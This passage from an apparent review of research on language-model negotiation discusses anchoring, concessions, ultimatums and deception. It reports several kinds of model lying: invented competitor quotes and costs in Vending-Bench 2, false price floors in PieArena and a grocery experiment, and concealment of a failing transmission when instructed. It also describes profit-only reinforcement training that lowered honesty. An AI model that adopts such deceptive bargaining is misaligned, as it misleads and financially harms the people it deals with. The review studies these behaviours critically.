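Only GPT-4.1-mini moved in the expected direction, and only as a buyer. With o4-mini, the desperate seller got $8,700 more than the sought-after one. Sellers played by the GPT-4.1 models anchored at 235 even when their bargaining position was weak. The finding that small models disregard leverage therefore holds up fairly well, better than the claim that they always go to the extremes.

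The prompts may explain some of the anchoring. The printed prompts for strong and weak buyers give a "target price" of $225,000, which is also the seller's minimum, and the weak seller's prompt still gives $240,000 as the preferred price. A model that starts from a figure in its instructions and doesn't adjust it would produce much the same results. The seller's minimum and the bargaining range also stay the same in the printed strong and weak versions, so the experiment tests whether models react to a described advantage.

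### Five larger models in a round-robin

Shah and colleagues used only mirror-play, in which a model negotiates with a copy of itself, whereas Bergemann and colleagues also paired different models. Each of their five models, all released in 2025, bargained as buyer and as seller against every model, including itself. The 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 products, 400 with a bargaining range and 200 without, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The seller posted a price, the buyer responded, and bargaining could last up to ten rounds. Models sent binding offers through a command separate from their messages, so a program can calculate every concession.

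The figures below cover the 400 products on which a deal was possible, averaged over all five opponents. Surplus shares count completed deals only.

| Role and model | Surplus share | Deal rate | Opening offer | Room conceded per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller: o3 | 77.0% | 95.6% | 3.04 × own floor | 55% | 6.9 |
| Seller: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6% | 91.7% | 2.06 × own floor | 43% | 7.1 |
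| Seller: GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 95.2% | 2.07 × own floor | 52% | 6.1 |
| Seller: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 94.9% | 2.14 × own floor | 54% | 6.0 |
| Seller: DeepSeek-V3 | 49.6% | 92.1% | 1.97 × own floor | 50% | 6.0 |
| Buyer: o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 39% below the ask | 47% | 6.5 |
| Buyer: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 40% below the ask | 51% | 7.1 |
| Buyer: DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94.4% | 34% below the ask | 52% | 6.7 |
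| Buyer: GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 36% below the ask | 53% | 6.1 |
| Buyer: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 37% below the ask | 67% | 5.7 |

Sellers did better than buyers in most pairings, which Bergemann and colleagues attribute to the seller naming the first price. The price data may also have helped sellers, because both sides could look up the product's lowest historical price, and every seller's floor was 10% to 40% below it. A buyer who used the price history to judge what was fair would offer well above the floor.

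The paper's analysis of behavioural drivers links o3's success to a very high opening offer, well-judged concessions and a willingness to keep talking. Starting high and coming down let o3 find out how much each buyer would pay. It took 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but 67.7% from a copy of itself. In each round, o3 gave up a larger share of the gap between its offer and its floor than any other seller did, but its high opening could still leave it asking for more. With a floor of $100, o3 would open at $304 and reach about $141 after two concessions at its average rate, while GPT-4.1 would open at $207 and reach about $125.

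### Did the stronger models open harder or hold out longer?

The two top scorers, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bargained differently as sellers. Only o3 opened much higher than the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened slightly lower than Flash, a smaller Gemini model, but it conceded more slowly, bargained for about one round longer, and won 15 percentage points more of the surplus. It also closed the fewest deals of any seller, as one would expect if holding out sometimes drives buyers away.

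The five buyers made fairly similar first counter-offers, and concession speed tracked their results more closely. The slower a buyer conceded, the larger its share of the surplus. Flash conceded fastest and got the smallest share, and it also closed the fewest deals, so conceding quickly didn't bring it more agreements.

Holding out therefore fits the stronger models' results better than opening high does. With only five models, though, such a ranking can arise by chance or from something else the better models do. The number of rounds also depends on both sides, and a long negotiation may be as much a result of refusing poor offers as a tactic in itself. Bergemann and colleagues mostly write that these behaviours are "associated with" success, which is all their data support. Their prompt also told all five models to open aggressively, so the tournament shows how far each model followed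 that advice but not what it would do without it.

The results for the 200 products without a bargaining range also suggest that opening offers don't explain everything. When o3 was the buyer, sellers agreed to a price below their own floor in 5% of these negotiations, and GPT-4.1 as the seller did so in 11.5%. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to o3's aggressive anchoring. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's first counter-offers were just as aggressive in the games where deals were possible, and no seller agreed to a price below its floor when Gemini was the buyer.

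*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further in separating a model's play from its opponent's by having each of 13 models haggle with a scripted opponent in the same 1,800 episodes. The leading models closed nearly every deal that was possible but differed in how much surplus they won. Since the opponent follows the same rules for everyone, those differences come from the models. However, each model chooses both its opening offer and its pace of concessions, so a ranking from this design can't separate the effects of the two.

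Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate recorded negotiations by DeepSeek-R1. This raised the larger model's share as a seller against GPT-4.1 from 39% to 58%, but cut its deal rate from 97% to 49%. Further training by trial and error, with a reward that gave no credit for rightly walking away, raised the deal rate to 99% and lowered the share to 40%.

### Experiments that set the opening offer

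Bianchi and colleagues, like Bergemann and colleagues, only correlate opening offers with results, whereas Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, changed the sellers' instructions. They ran 322 negotiations per condition over 161 products from online classified adverts, with GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 each playing both sides. In one condition, they also told the seller to "offer a higher price than your target price at the initial stage".

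Their score for the seller is 0 at a notional minimum price and 1 at its target. The instruction raised it in all four cases:

| Model on both sides | No instruction | Seller told to open high | Buyer also warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

In price terms, the instruction moved the average deal towards the seller by 26% to 44% of the distance between the two sides' targets. Telling the buyer about the tactic reversed only part of this shift. GPT-4o and Llama 3 buyers gave slightly higher satisfaction ratings for some parts of the negotiation even though they had paid more. Takenami and colleagues suggest that a buyer counts the seller's retreat from a high figure as its own success.

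A buyer that reasons at length before replying can resist a high opening offer better, but the evidence is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, lost 0.26 points to the high opening, compared with 0.41 for Qwen2.5, and lost nothing on average once warned. OpenAI's o1 lost 0.40 without a warning, about the same as GPT-4o's 0.38. It did better than GPT-4o only with the warning, losing 0.20 compared with 0.32. In one negotiation over a flat, the seller opened at $2,850 against both warned buyers. GPT-4o ended up at $2,400, while o1 kept pushing towards its own target and paid $1,950.

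Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about hardball tactics. First, the buyers knew their target price but had no ceiling, because the researchers added the notional limits afterwards to calculate scores. A buyer with a firm maximum might have been harder to push to a higher price. Second, the instruction may have changed more than the opening offer. In a printed example about the same flat, it raised the opening offer by $200, from $2,550 to $2,750, but raised the final price by $300, from $2,150 to $2,450. The seller also conceded $100 less after opening, so the gain can't all be due to the anchor.

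Fixing the opening price avoids that problem. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), GPT and Gemini models bargained over a camera, with the seller's starting price set at either $550 or $520. The higher start generally led to a higher final price. When the buyer made the first offer instead, the average price was lower than with either starting price. Together with the result from Takenami and colleagues, this makes it quite likely that the opening offer has a causal effect, at least for models from 2024 and early 2025. But the model with the highest opening offer won't necessarily win a tournament, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show.

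The evidence on slow concessions is less direct. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) assigned emotions to the negotiators and measured how fast the seller's price fell. Sellers conceded unusually slowly to happy buyers, yet those buyers reached agreement more often than any others. Slower concessions therefore don't always mean fewer deals, but the buyers' cheerful messages may have made up for the sellers' slowness.

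Holding out can also reduce the value of a deal, an effect missing from the round-robin because its players lost nothing by waiting. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models bargained over supply contracts that lost value with every round. The most capable models took 3.25 rounds on average and the weakest took 2.75, compared with 1.25 in a theoretical benchmark for fully rational players. Across all the models, delay used up 21% to 34% of the surplus the two sides could have shared.

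## Bluffs and false claims

Language models negotiating in free-form messages often justify their prices with false claims. They misstate the lowest price they could accept, or invent a cost, a strict boss or a competitor's quote. Miceli-Barone and colleagues note that words like "lying" and "honesty" are metaphors here and don't imply that a model has real intentions.

### Which models lie, and when

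In PieArena, Zhu and colleagues used a GPT-5 judge to count the lies in matches between different models. The table gives lies per message for nine of the 13 models in base mode, without planning help. The overall figure for o4-mini-high is calculated from its rates in the separate cases.

| Model | All three cases | Price-only case | Multi-issue cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
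| GPT-5.2 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Grok 3 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Zhu and colleagues report an overall lying rate of 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 33.9% for GPT-5.2, 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.3% for Grok 4. Grok 3 Mini, which is not in the table, had an even lower rate.

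Twelve of the 13 models lied more when they haggled over the price of a contractor's job than in multi-issue negotiations over a job offer or a license. The lying rate rose from 6.4% to 46.8% for o4-mini-high but hardly changed for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, lying half as often over price as in the multi-issue negotiations.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that when only a price is at stake, claims are harder to check and a negotiator has little to argue with except stories about costs, urgency and outside quotes. The second reason is more convincing. A candidate can't see a recruiter's private instructions, and a homeowner can't see a contractor's, so the claims are about equally hard to check. But the recruiter can discuss real trade-offs between salary and start date, while the contractor can only argue about the price.

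The judge may also account for some of the rise, since it can count a contractor's invented material costs as lies even if he misstates nothing about his own position. Only one case was price-only, so its peculiarities could also explain part of the difference.

### Do the liars get more of the surplus?

The models that lied most in the price game didn't win the most. GPT-5 took the largest average share of the surplus, 63%, with 0.29 lies per message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest lie rate and got only 42%, while Grok 3 Mini had the lowest and got 45%. Giving every model the extra planning steps of pro mode raised GPT-4.1's lie rate from 0.38 to 0.62, but its share fell from 52% to 46%. (Its opponents had the same help, so their improvement may explain the fall.)

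Comparing models in this way mixes up lying with every other difference between them. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran a regression on individual deals that adjusts for which two models were playing. It covers 3,270 deals from the multi-issue cases in which both sides did better than their outside options. If p is the first side's expected share of the surplus, their estimate is

log(p / (1 − p)) = 0.136 ΔL − 0.957 ΔR + 0.019 ΔV + 0.002 ΔA + adjustments.

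Each Δ is the first side's score minus the second side's. L is the number of lies per message, and R is the reputation score, here on a scale from 0 to 1. V indicates whether the model wrote its final answer in the required format, and A indicates whether it correctly calculated the value of its own deal. The adjustments account for the case, the mode and each model's identity.

A ΔL of 1 means that a negotiator told one more lie per message than the other side, for example four lies to none when each side sends four messages. In an otherwise even match, this would raise the negotiator's expected share from 50% to 53.4%. The average increase across all deals is 3.23 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 5.2.

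That gap is wider than usual. The standard deviation of ΔL, a rough measure of a typical gap, is 0.575, or a little over two extra lies in four messages. A gap of 0.575 goes with 1.9 percentage points more surplus, which would be about 0.4 of the 20 available in the bicycle sale.

The relationship is still a correlation after the adjustments. The regression controls for stable differences between models, such as a general tendency to lie and bargain well, but not for differences between matches played by the same model. When a model holds out for more, it has to justify more refusals and so has more occasions to invent a reason. The tough demands could then cause both the larger share and the lies. An opponent who keeps asking for justifications could also prompt more false ones.

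The regression also leaves out failed deals, so it doesn't count deals lost because of a lie. To measure the effect of a lie, researchers would have to randomly assign some negotiators to make a false claim while keeping their offers the same.

### A good reputation with a high lie rate

GPT-5.2 had the best average reputation score, at 0.644, followed by GPT-5 at 0.641 and Gemini 3 Pro at 0.637. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 also had the two highest lie rates. Grok 3 Mini lied very little but had the lowest reputation, at 0.564.

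The reputation judge reads the conversation but not the private instructions, so it can notice a contradiction or a broken promise but usually can't tell that a competing quote never existed. Its scores therefore reflect how a negotiator would look to someone it had deceived. The order at the top is also uncertain because the judge is GPT-5.2. GPT judges scored GPT models about 0.013 too high relative to other judges, which is more than the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

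In Zhu and colleagues' regression, negotiators with worse reputations tended to get a larger share of the surplus. A reputation score 0.078 (one standard deviation) lower than the opponent's was associated with a share 1.8 percentage points larger, a relationship about as strong as the one with lying. No negotiators remembered earlier deals with each other, so the data can't show whether the extra surplus would be worth the lost goodwill in later deals.

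### Knowing more and getting less

Miceli-Barone and colleagues instead controlled what each side knew. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, each against a copy of itself. The models haggled over ten cheap grocery items for up to six rounds. Each round worked like Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-price game, except that the two sides also sent messages. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

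The trials covered four information conditions: both sides knew each other's reservation price, only the seller knew the buyer's, only the buyer knew the seller's, or neither knew the other's. A side that didn't know the other's reservation price knew the range it came from. Each model negotiated over every grocery item eight times in each condition, for 320 trials in all, and a worthwhile deal was always possible.

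For all five models, the better-informed side did poorly. Economic theory suggests that it should do well, because a seller who knows that the buyer can pay $2.55 could ask for $2.54 and refuse to move.

When two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 negotiated and only the seller knew both limits, they reached a deal in 79 of 80 trials (a rate of 0.988). The buyer averaged 0.701 of the available surplus and the seller 0.287, counting the failed trial as zero for both. In the 79 deals alone, the buyer got 71% and the seller 29%. When both copies knew both limits, the buyer got only 52%. The seller had the same knowledge in both conditions, so the buyer's ignorance raised the buyer's share.

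The next table shows the informed side's average share, with failed deals counted as zero, and its honesty score from a GPT-5.2 judge. A score of 0 means lying outright about one's price limit, 1 means making misleading claims without technically lying, and 2 means withholding unhelpful information without misleading anyone. Scores of 3 and 4 indicate increasing openness.

| Model | Informed seller's share | Its honesty | Informed buyer's share | Its honesty |
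|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 1.09 | 32% | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 1.04 | 35% | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 1.20 | 37% | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 1.13 | 33% | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 1.25 | 35% | 1.23 |

The informed side was misleading and got less than half of the surplus in every case. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think it gave way to an extreme opening offer from the uninformed side. Simple arithmetic supports this explanation. Suppose a kilogram of rice has a floor of $1.65 and a ceiling of $2.55, the middle of each range in the experiment. A seller who knows the ceiling has no reason to ask for more than $2.55. A buyer who knows only that the floor lies between $1.20 and $2.10 might well open at $1.20. If they settle halfway between those prices, at about $1.88, the seller gets 25% of the surplus.

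The same reasoning predicts that an informed buyer gets 25%, because an uninformed seller could open at $3.00. It predicts an even split when both sides know the limits or neither does. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results were close to these predictions in all four conditions. The informed side seems to have opened with reasonable offers because it knew the other side's limit, which put it at a disadvantage against an opponent who opened with unreasonable ones.

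The paper also attributes the unequal prices to the combination of deceptive informed agents and credulous uninformed ones. This explanation must be incomplete, because a buyer who believed a seller's inflated floor would pay more, not less. The judge did find the uninformed side fairly trusting, at 2.25 to 2.69 on a scale where 2 means examining claims critically and 3 means tending to accept them. But the effect of the opening offers outweighed any effect the false claims had on the price.

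The theoretical benchmark is also a somewhat unfair standard for the models. An informed seller can take nearly everything only if the buyer believes the offer is final, and nothing in the first five rounds makes an offer final. Schelling's point about commitment applies here, because knowing the buyer's ceiling doesn't give the seller a way to commit to that price.

The result also doesn't show that lying is useless. All the informed agents tended to mislead, so there were no honest ones for comparison, and honest ones might have done even worse. In one printed conversation, Claude Opus 4.7 was selling a loaf of bread and told the buyer that it couldn't go below $2.30, although its floor was $1.32. They traded at $2.30, which gave the seller 74% of the surplus. In another, a GPT-5.2 seller truthfully told the buyer that its minimum for two pounds of bananas was $1.20. It still sold them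 for $1.55 and got 44% of the surplus. In both trials, neither side knew the other's limit.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also plot each model's average honesty against its average profit. All five models earned about half the surplus, while their honesty ranged from 1.11 for Claude Opus 4.7 to about 1.36 for three of the others. Mirror-play puts the average profit near half whatever a model says, so these results don't show whether honesty lowers profit.

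### Training a negotiator on profit

Because the untrained models gained so little from their misleading claims, the researchers tested what would happen if a model practised. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. The reward was the model's share of the surplus, or zero if the deal failed, with no term for honesty. They used two training methods, GRPO and CISPO, which differ mainly in how they limit each update to the model.

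They first trained one side and left the other unchanged. The table compares each trained model with the untrained one on the same scenarios. In all four rows, only the trained side knew both limits, as it had during training. Price changes are fractions of the surplus in completed deals.

| Trained side and method | Change in price | Change in its honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
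| Buyer, CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

Both trained buyers earned more overall, by 34% of the surplus with GRPO and 37% with CISPO. The trained sellers also got better prices, but their deal rate fell by 13 percentage points with GRPO and 28 with CISPO.

The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's ceiling. An untrained buyer that had gained 63% of the surplus from the original seller now lost about 3%. The game's rules allow such a price only if the buyer bids above its ceiling. The result therefore depends on a weak buyer as well as a ruthless seller, and a more capable buyer might have refused.

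The fall in honesty is harder to interpret. Miceli-Barone and colleagues print the opening messages of two sales of salt, both with a floor of $4.52 and a ceiling of $6.17. The untrained seller said it wanted a fair price and asked for $5.50. A trained seller said nearly the same but asked for $7.00. The judge gave the untrained seller 2 for honesty and the trained one 0, the score for an outright lie about its floor. The trained seller's printed message does not mention a floor. It could have lied in the second round, which the judge also saw, or the judge may have marked it down for its price.

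According to the paper, the trained models' language stayed bland while their offers became extreme. The judge's scores also seem to depend on more than the speaker's own words. The judge rated an untrained buyer 0.46 points more credulous when it faced the GRPO-trained seller, although the buyer's training hadn't changed. The buyer may have behaved differently with a tougher seller, or the judge may have inferred credulity from the bad deal. The finding that training made the model greedier is therefore well supported, but it is less certain, though still likely, that the model learned to make more false statements.

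During training, the researchers had the model try each scenario 16 times and rewarded it according to how the attempts ranked, rather than by raw profit. When they used raw profit instead, the trained buyer's honesty still fell, by 0.30 under GRPO and by 0.18 under CISPO, so ranking made the drop larger but wasn't needed to produce it.

Finally, a single model was trained to play both buyer and seller against itself. After this training, prices mostly moved towards the seller, and fewer negotiations ended in a deal. When only the buyer knew both price limits, the CISPO-trained pair realized 83% of the total possible surplus, compared with 90% before training. The seller gained 15% of the possible surplus, and the buyer lost 22%. The largest loss of total surplus, 14 percentage points, came when the trained model sold to an untrained buyer and neither knew the other's limit.

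When neither side knew the other's limit, the jointly trained seller's honesty also fell, by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO. Although each copy had learned to press for more, their combined gains fell. A company that trained its negotiating agents on profit alone could get the same result if its suppliers trained theirs the same way.

### Bluffing with face-down cards

A player can also bluff without writing anything. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) adapts a German card game in which players collect sets of animals through auctions and private trades. In a private trade, one player challenges another who holds the same kind of animal and lays money cards face down. The opponent can see the number of cards but not their values, and some are worth zero.

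If the opponent accepts, the challenger gets the animal for the money offered. If the opponent makes a face-down counteroffer instead, the players swap the money, and whoever put down more takes an animal from the other. A bluff is an offer containing only zeros. It wins an animal for nothing if the opponent accepts, but a counteroffer of just 10 beats it.

The workshop abstract for *Cattle Trade*, which covers six models and 33 games, reports that pure bluffing strategies underperformed. Success was associated with making substantial offers in trades and using the auctioneer's right to keep an animal by paying the highest bid. Müller and Müller later expanded the experiment to seven models, three simple rule-based programs and 242 games.

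In the 98 games used for the main ranking, Gemini 3 Flash won most often, in 73% of its games, and only 8.8% of its offers were bluffs. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the second-best language model and bluffed least, at 7.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite came last and bluffed the most of the language models, at 25.7%.

Bluffing does not necessarily lose games. One of the rule-based programs, TrackerAgent, bluffed in 27.0% of its offers and still came second overall. It tracks every card it has seen and adjusts its offers to how much money the opponent probably has. Gemini 3 Flash also timed its bluffs, offering zeros to opponents who had run out of money. This is safe because a player with no money can only tie the offer, and the challenger wins after three ties.

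Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, by contrast, often offered zero because it had spent all its money. In one game, it challenged for a goose with no money and lost to an opponent who could beat it with 10. The bluff rate counts this as a bluff, although the model had nothing else to offer. The models were cheap, ran with little reasoning, and couldn't send each other messages. Their results are therefore more relevant to when a player should bluff than to whether stronger models bluff better in conversation.

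### Lies that a model was told to tell

Some experiments explicitly require deception. Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out Loud*, had models sell a 2016 Nissan Altima listed at $12,600. The seller knew that the transmission was failing and might cost about $6,000 to replace within months, but was instructed not to reveal the diagnosis or the symptoms.

A small monitoring model compared each seller's private reasoning with its messages and flagged between 83 and 179 deceptions per 100 negotiations, depending on the pair of models. Coffey and colleagues checked 60 of these flags and found 50 correct. The smallest seller model had the most flags but also the most false flags, partly because it sometimes got confused about its role.

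These figures show that the models will conceal a defect when ordered to. The researchers describe the behavior as deliberately induced, so the counts don't measure how often a model would hide a defect on its own initiative, and they aren't comparable with PieArena's lie rates.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment is a better test of unprompted deception because its printed instructions contain no direction to mislead anyone. They include a role, a personality, a price limit, the rules and a request for a brief private strategy before each message. The misleading claims came from the model's own way of playing a seller or buyer who wants a good price.

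Haggling gives both sides an obvious motive to lie, and a model trained on human writing has presumably read many examples of shopkeepers who claim to be losing money. Without another test condition that asks the model to bargain honestly, it's hard to tell how firmly it would stick to the deception.

### Is a false floor a fair move?

One reply to these findings is that everyone expects people to bluff about their limits when they haggle. A buyer who hears "I can't go below 55" doesn't take 55 as the true floor, so the seller gains a little room to bargain without really deceiving anyone. An invented rival bid is more deceptive because it reports a specific event, and buyers have no convention for discounting it. Schelling similarly distinguishes tactical fooling from deception about facts.

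The reply is a partly valid criticism of the measurements. Zhu and colleagues count an invented rival bid and a misstated reservation price as one lie each, and their overall rates don't separate the two, so a model with a rate of 0.3 might be inventing competitors or merely understating its budget. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' scale is even harder to reconcile with the reply, because it gives its lowest score for lying about one's own price limit, which is acceptable according to the reply. A low honesty score on this scale is therefore weak evidence that a model would commit what most people would call fraud.

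But the two kinds of statement differ less than the reply suggests. If the bicycle seller says that her lowest possible price is 55, she implies that she has something better than the shop's offer of 40. If she says "Someone offered me 57", she makes the same kind of false suggestion in more detail. Models also tend to give a reason for a false limit. The Claude Opus 4.7 bread seller said that $1.50 barely covered the flour and the time, when any price above $1.32 was a gain. That goes beyond announcing a tough position, because it is a false claim about costs.

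The excuse also works only if the listener knows the custom. Two experienced dealers can discount each other's claims, but a person who asks a shop's chatbot for its lowest price may reasonably expect a straight answer. In the grocery experiment, the uninformed models tended to believe claims when they knew the other side was better informed. When neither side knew the other's limit, most were more skeptical, with credulity scores mostly between 1.4 and 1.9.

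On balance, the reply justifies treating a plain "I won't go lower" leniently. It doesn't justify the same leniency toward invented bids, bosses or costs, and it doesn't excuse hiding a failing transmission, which misleads the buyer about the product as well as the price. A lie rate broken down by these categories would be much more useful for judging whether a model is safe to bargain with.

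## Threats and ultimatums

A threat changes what the listener expects to happen after a refusal, while a false claim changes what the listener believes about the facts. The force of a threat therefore depends on what the rules let the speaker do next. In some games, a negotiator can only end the talks. In others, it will meet the same partner again and can refuse to trade, and in a few it can leave the other side worse off than if they had never met.

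### Threatening to leave

Suppose the bicycle seller writes "55, or this conversation is over" to the buyer whose ceiling is 60, and that they would settle at 50 if he refused and she stayed. He gains 5 if he accepts. If he refuses, he gains 10 if she stays and nothing if she leaves, which is worth 10 × (1 − p) on average, where p is the chance that she leaves. He should therefore accept only if p is above 50%.

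For a buyer with ceiling v who faces a demand of P and expects a later price of P′, the rule is to yield if

p > (P − P′) / (v − P′).

The higher the price a seller demands in an ultimatum, the more believable her threat to leave has to be. If she demands 52, a 20% chance that she'll leave is enough to make the buyer pay. If she demands 58, he should hold out unless the chance is above 80%.

As long as time remains, a seller who cares only about money will leave an offer of 50 only if her outside option is worth more than that, so the buyer can estimate p as the chance that her floor is above 50. If he thinks her floor is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 55, p is 20%. Refusing and offering 50 is then worth 8 to him on average, while accepting is worth 5, so he should refuse. A stubborn seller may walk out anyway, which raises p, but her saying "final" doesn't raise it by much, since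 a seller with a floor of 40 can say the same.

An offer made in the last round is final, whatever the players say about it. Suppose two players divide $100 over two rounds, and the second player makes the last proposal. She can offer $1 and keep $99, because $1 is better than nothing. She'll therefore turn down anything below $99 in the first round if waiting costs her nothing. If the money shrinks by 20% between rounds, her $99 is worth only $79.20 at the start, and the first player can settle in the first round by offering her $80. NegotiationArena's version of this game has up to eight rounds and no cost of delay, so in theory whoever proposes last has nearly all the power.

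People don't always accept a small gain over nothing. In *Deal or No Deal?*, many people who negotiated with the hard-bargaining program chose to get nothing rather than give in. A model that assumes the other side will always accept $1 could lose many deals with people, and perhaps with models trained on what people write.

A last round with sealed prices works differently, because neither side can respond to the other's price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used this arrangement in their grocery sales. Suppose the seller has announced that she'll post 55 in the last round, and the buyer thinks she'll do so with probability p and otherwise post 45. If he bids 55, he gains 5 if she posts 55, and 10 if she posts 45, since he then pays the midpoint of 50. If he bids 45, he gains 15 if she was bluffing and nothing if she wasn't. Bidding 55 is better if p is above 50%, the same threshold as before.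 But he has to bid without seeing whether she kept her word, and neither of them can change their price if he guesses wrong.

A negotiator can make a threat to leave more believable by inventing an alternative. Models do this regularly in *Vending-Bench 2*, a benchmark from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses. In it, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, buys stock by emailing suppliers, and is scored on the money it has at the end. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes an email in which Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00 for a soda. The current supplier actually charged $1.35 and had refused Opus 5.5's request for $1.00.

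The new supplier matched the invented quote. It could have charged anything below $1.35 and still offered a better deal, so believing the claim may have cost it up to 34 cents a can. The email contained no explicit threat, but a supplier reading it would expect to lose the order by asking for much more. Grok 4.7 used a similar method when it asked one wholesaler, whose price was $2.55, to match $2.45, and soon afterwards told another supplier that its "other wholesaler" was already at $2.45.

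In another run, Opus 5.5 invented a price list by multiplying the prices it had really paid by about 0.79, and presented it as the list of a previous distributor that had just closed. It couldn't threaten to go back to a closed distributor, so the list could serve only as an anchor.

Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This test is stricter than PieArena's, which can count any invented detail used as leverage, so the examples are fairly reliable evidence of lying. However, the post quotes selected cases, which don't show how often models lie.

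### How seldom anyone counts ultimatums

The scores in the buy-sell arenas NegotiationArena, GLEE and PieArena don't count "final offers" or walk-away threats, or how often the speaker followed through on them. A high surplus share could therefore reflect many successful ultimatums or none.

Researchers could easily count some bluffs using the messages and offers that the arenas already store. They could search for announcements such as "this is my final offer" and check whether the speaker later improved on it. But an ultimatum is tested only when the other side refuses it. Suppose that models issue 100 ultimatums, the other side accepts 70, and the speakers stay and concede in 24 of the remaining 30. The failure rate among tested ultimatums is 80%, but the number of bluffs among the accepted ones is unknown. The other side may have accepted those ultimatums because they were more credible.

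An experimenter could test how a model responds to ultimatums by replacing its opponent with a script. The script would make the same final offer in every match and, if the model refused, leave in a set fraction of matches chosen at random. If shown how often the script had left after earlier refusals, a sensible buyer would accept an offer of 55 when that rate was 70% and refuse it when the rate was 30%. A model that accepted equally often at both rates would be reacting to the wording of the ultimatum and not to the risk. Averages from cross-play can't separate these two reactions, because each model meets opponents that differ in their offers, messages and willingness to leave.

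### Refusing to trade again

When the same two parties trade repeatedly, one can punish the other without ending the relationship. In the *PACT* benchmark, the same buyer and seller bargain for 20 rounds, exchange messages and receive a cumulative score.

To see when a threat should work in such a game, suppose that in each round the seller has an item that costs her 40 and is worth 60 to the buyer, and that they have been trading at 50. She now demands 55 in every remaining round and threatens to stop trading for k rounds if he refuses. With R rounds left, paying gives him 5R. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, he loses k rounds of trade and then goes back to gaining 10 a round, for a total of 10 × (R − k). If he puts the chance of a boycott at q, he should yield only if

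q × k > R / 2.

With 20 rounds left, even a boycott that was certain to happen would have to last more than 10 rounds to make giving in worthwhile. If the chance of a boycott were 50%, no boycott would be long enough. A permanent price rise is expensive, so a buyer who looks ahead should accept quite a lot of punishment before agreeing to one.

A demand for a single round is much easier to enforce. Suppose the seller wants 55 just this once and threatens to sit out the next round if the buyer refuses. Yielding costs him 5 and a boycott would cost him 10, so he should pay if the chance of a boycott is above 50%. But she may ask again, and if she makes the same demand in all 20 rounds and he always pays, he loses 100, half of what he would have gained.

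A boycott also costs the seller, who gives up 10 in each round without a trade, so a two-round boycott costs her 20. If it makes the buyer pay 55 from then on, she recovers 5 a round and needs four rounds to break even. She could come out ahead if she started in round 3, but not in round 17, when only two rounds would remain after the boycott. A buyer should therefore take an early threat more seriously than a late one, and in round 20 the seller has no future trade left to refuse.

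Two fully rational players would ignore every threat to stop trading if one side names a price, the other can only accept or reject it, and both know each other's limits. A threat about the future is empty in round 20 because it is the last round. In round 19, both players know that nothing they say can affect round 20, so a threat is empty there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1.

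The argument fails if both sides post their prices at the same time. In the last round, if each expects the other to post 55, neither can gain by posting anything else, and the same is true of 45. The final round then has more than one stable outcome, so the seller can credibly say that she'll insist on 55 if the buyer behaves badly and settle for 45 if he behaves well. The argument also weakens when limits are private, since the buyer can't tell whether a seller who refuses 50 is punishing him or has a floor of 52. He may come to expect high prices after an early refusal, whatever the reason for it.

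A cumulative score falls by the same amount whether a round failed because of a punishment, a misjudged price or a limit that didn't allow a deal. The sequence of offers gives more evidence of the cause. If a seller with a constant cost accepted 50 in round 6 but refuses 50 in round 8, just after the buyer broke a promise, retaliation is a good explanation. If the seller refuses 42 in round 8, it may simply want more money. The messages can also help, but a model may announce a punishment that it doesn't carry out, or punish without announcing it.

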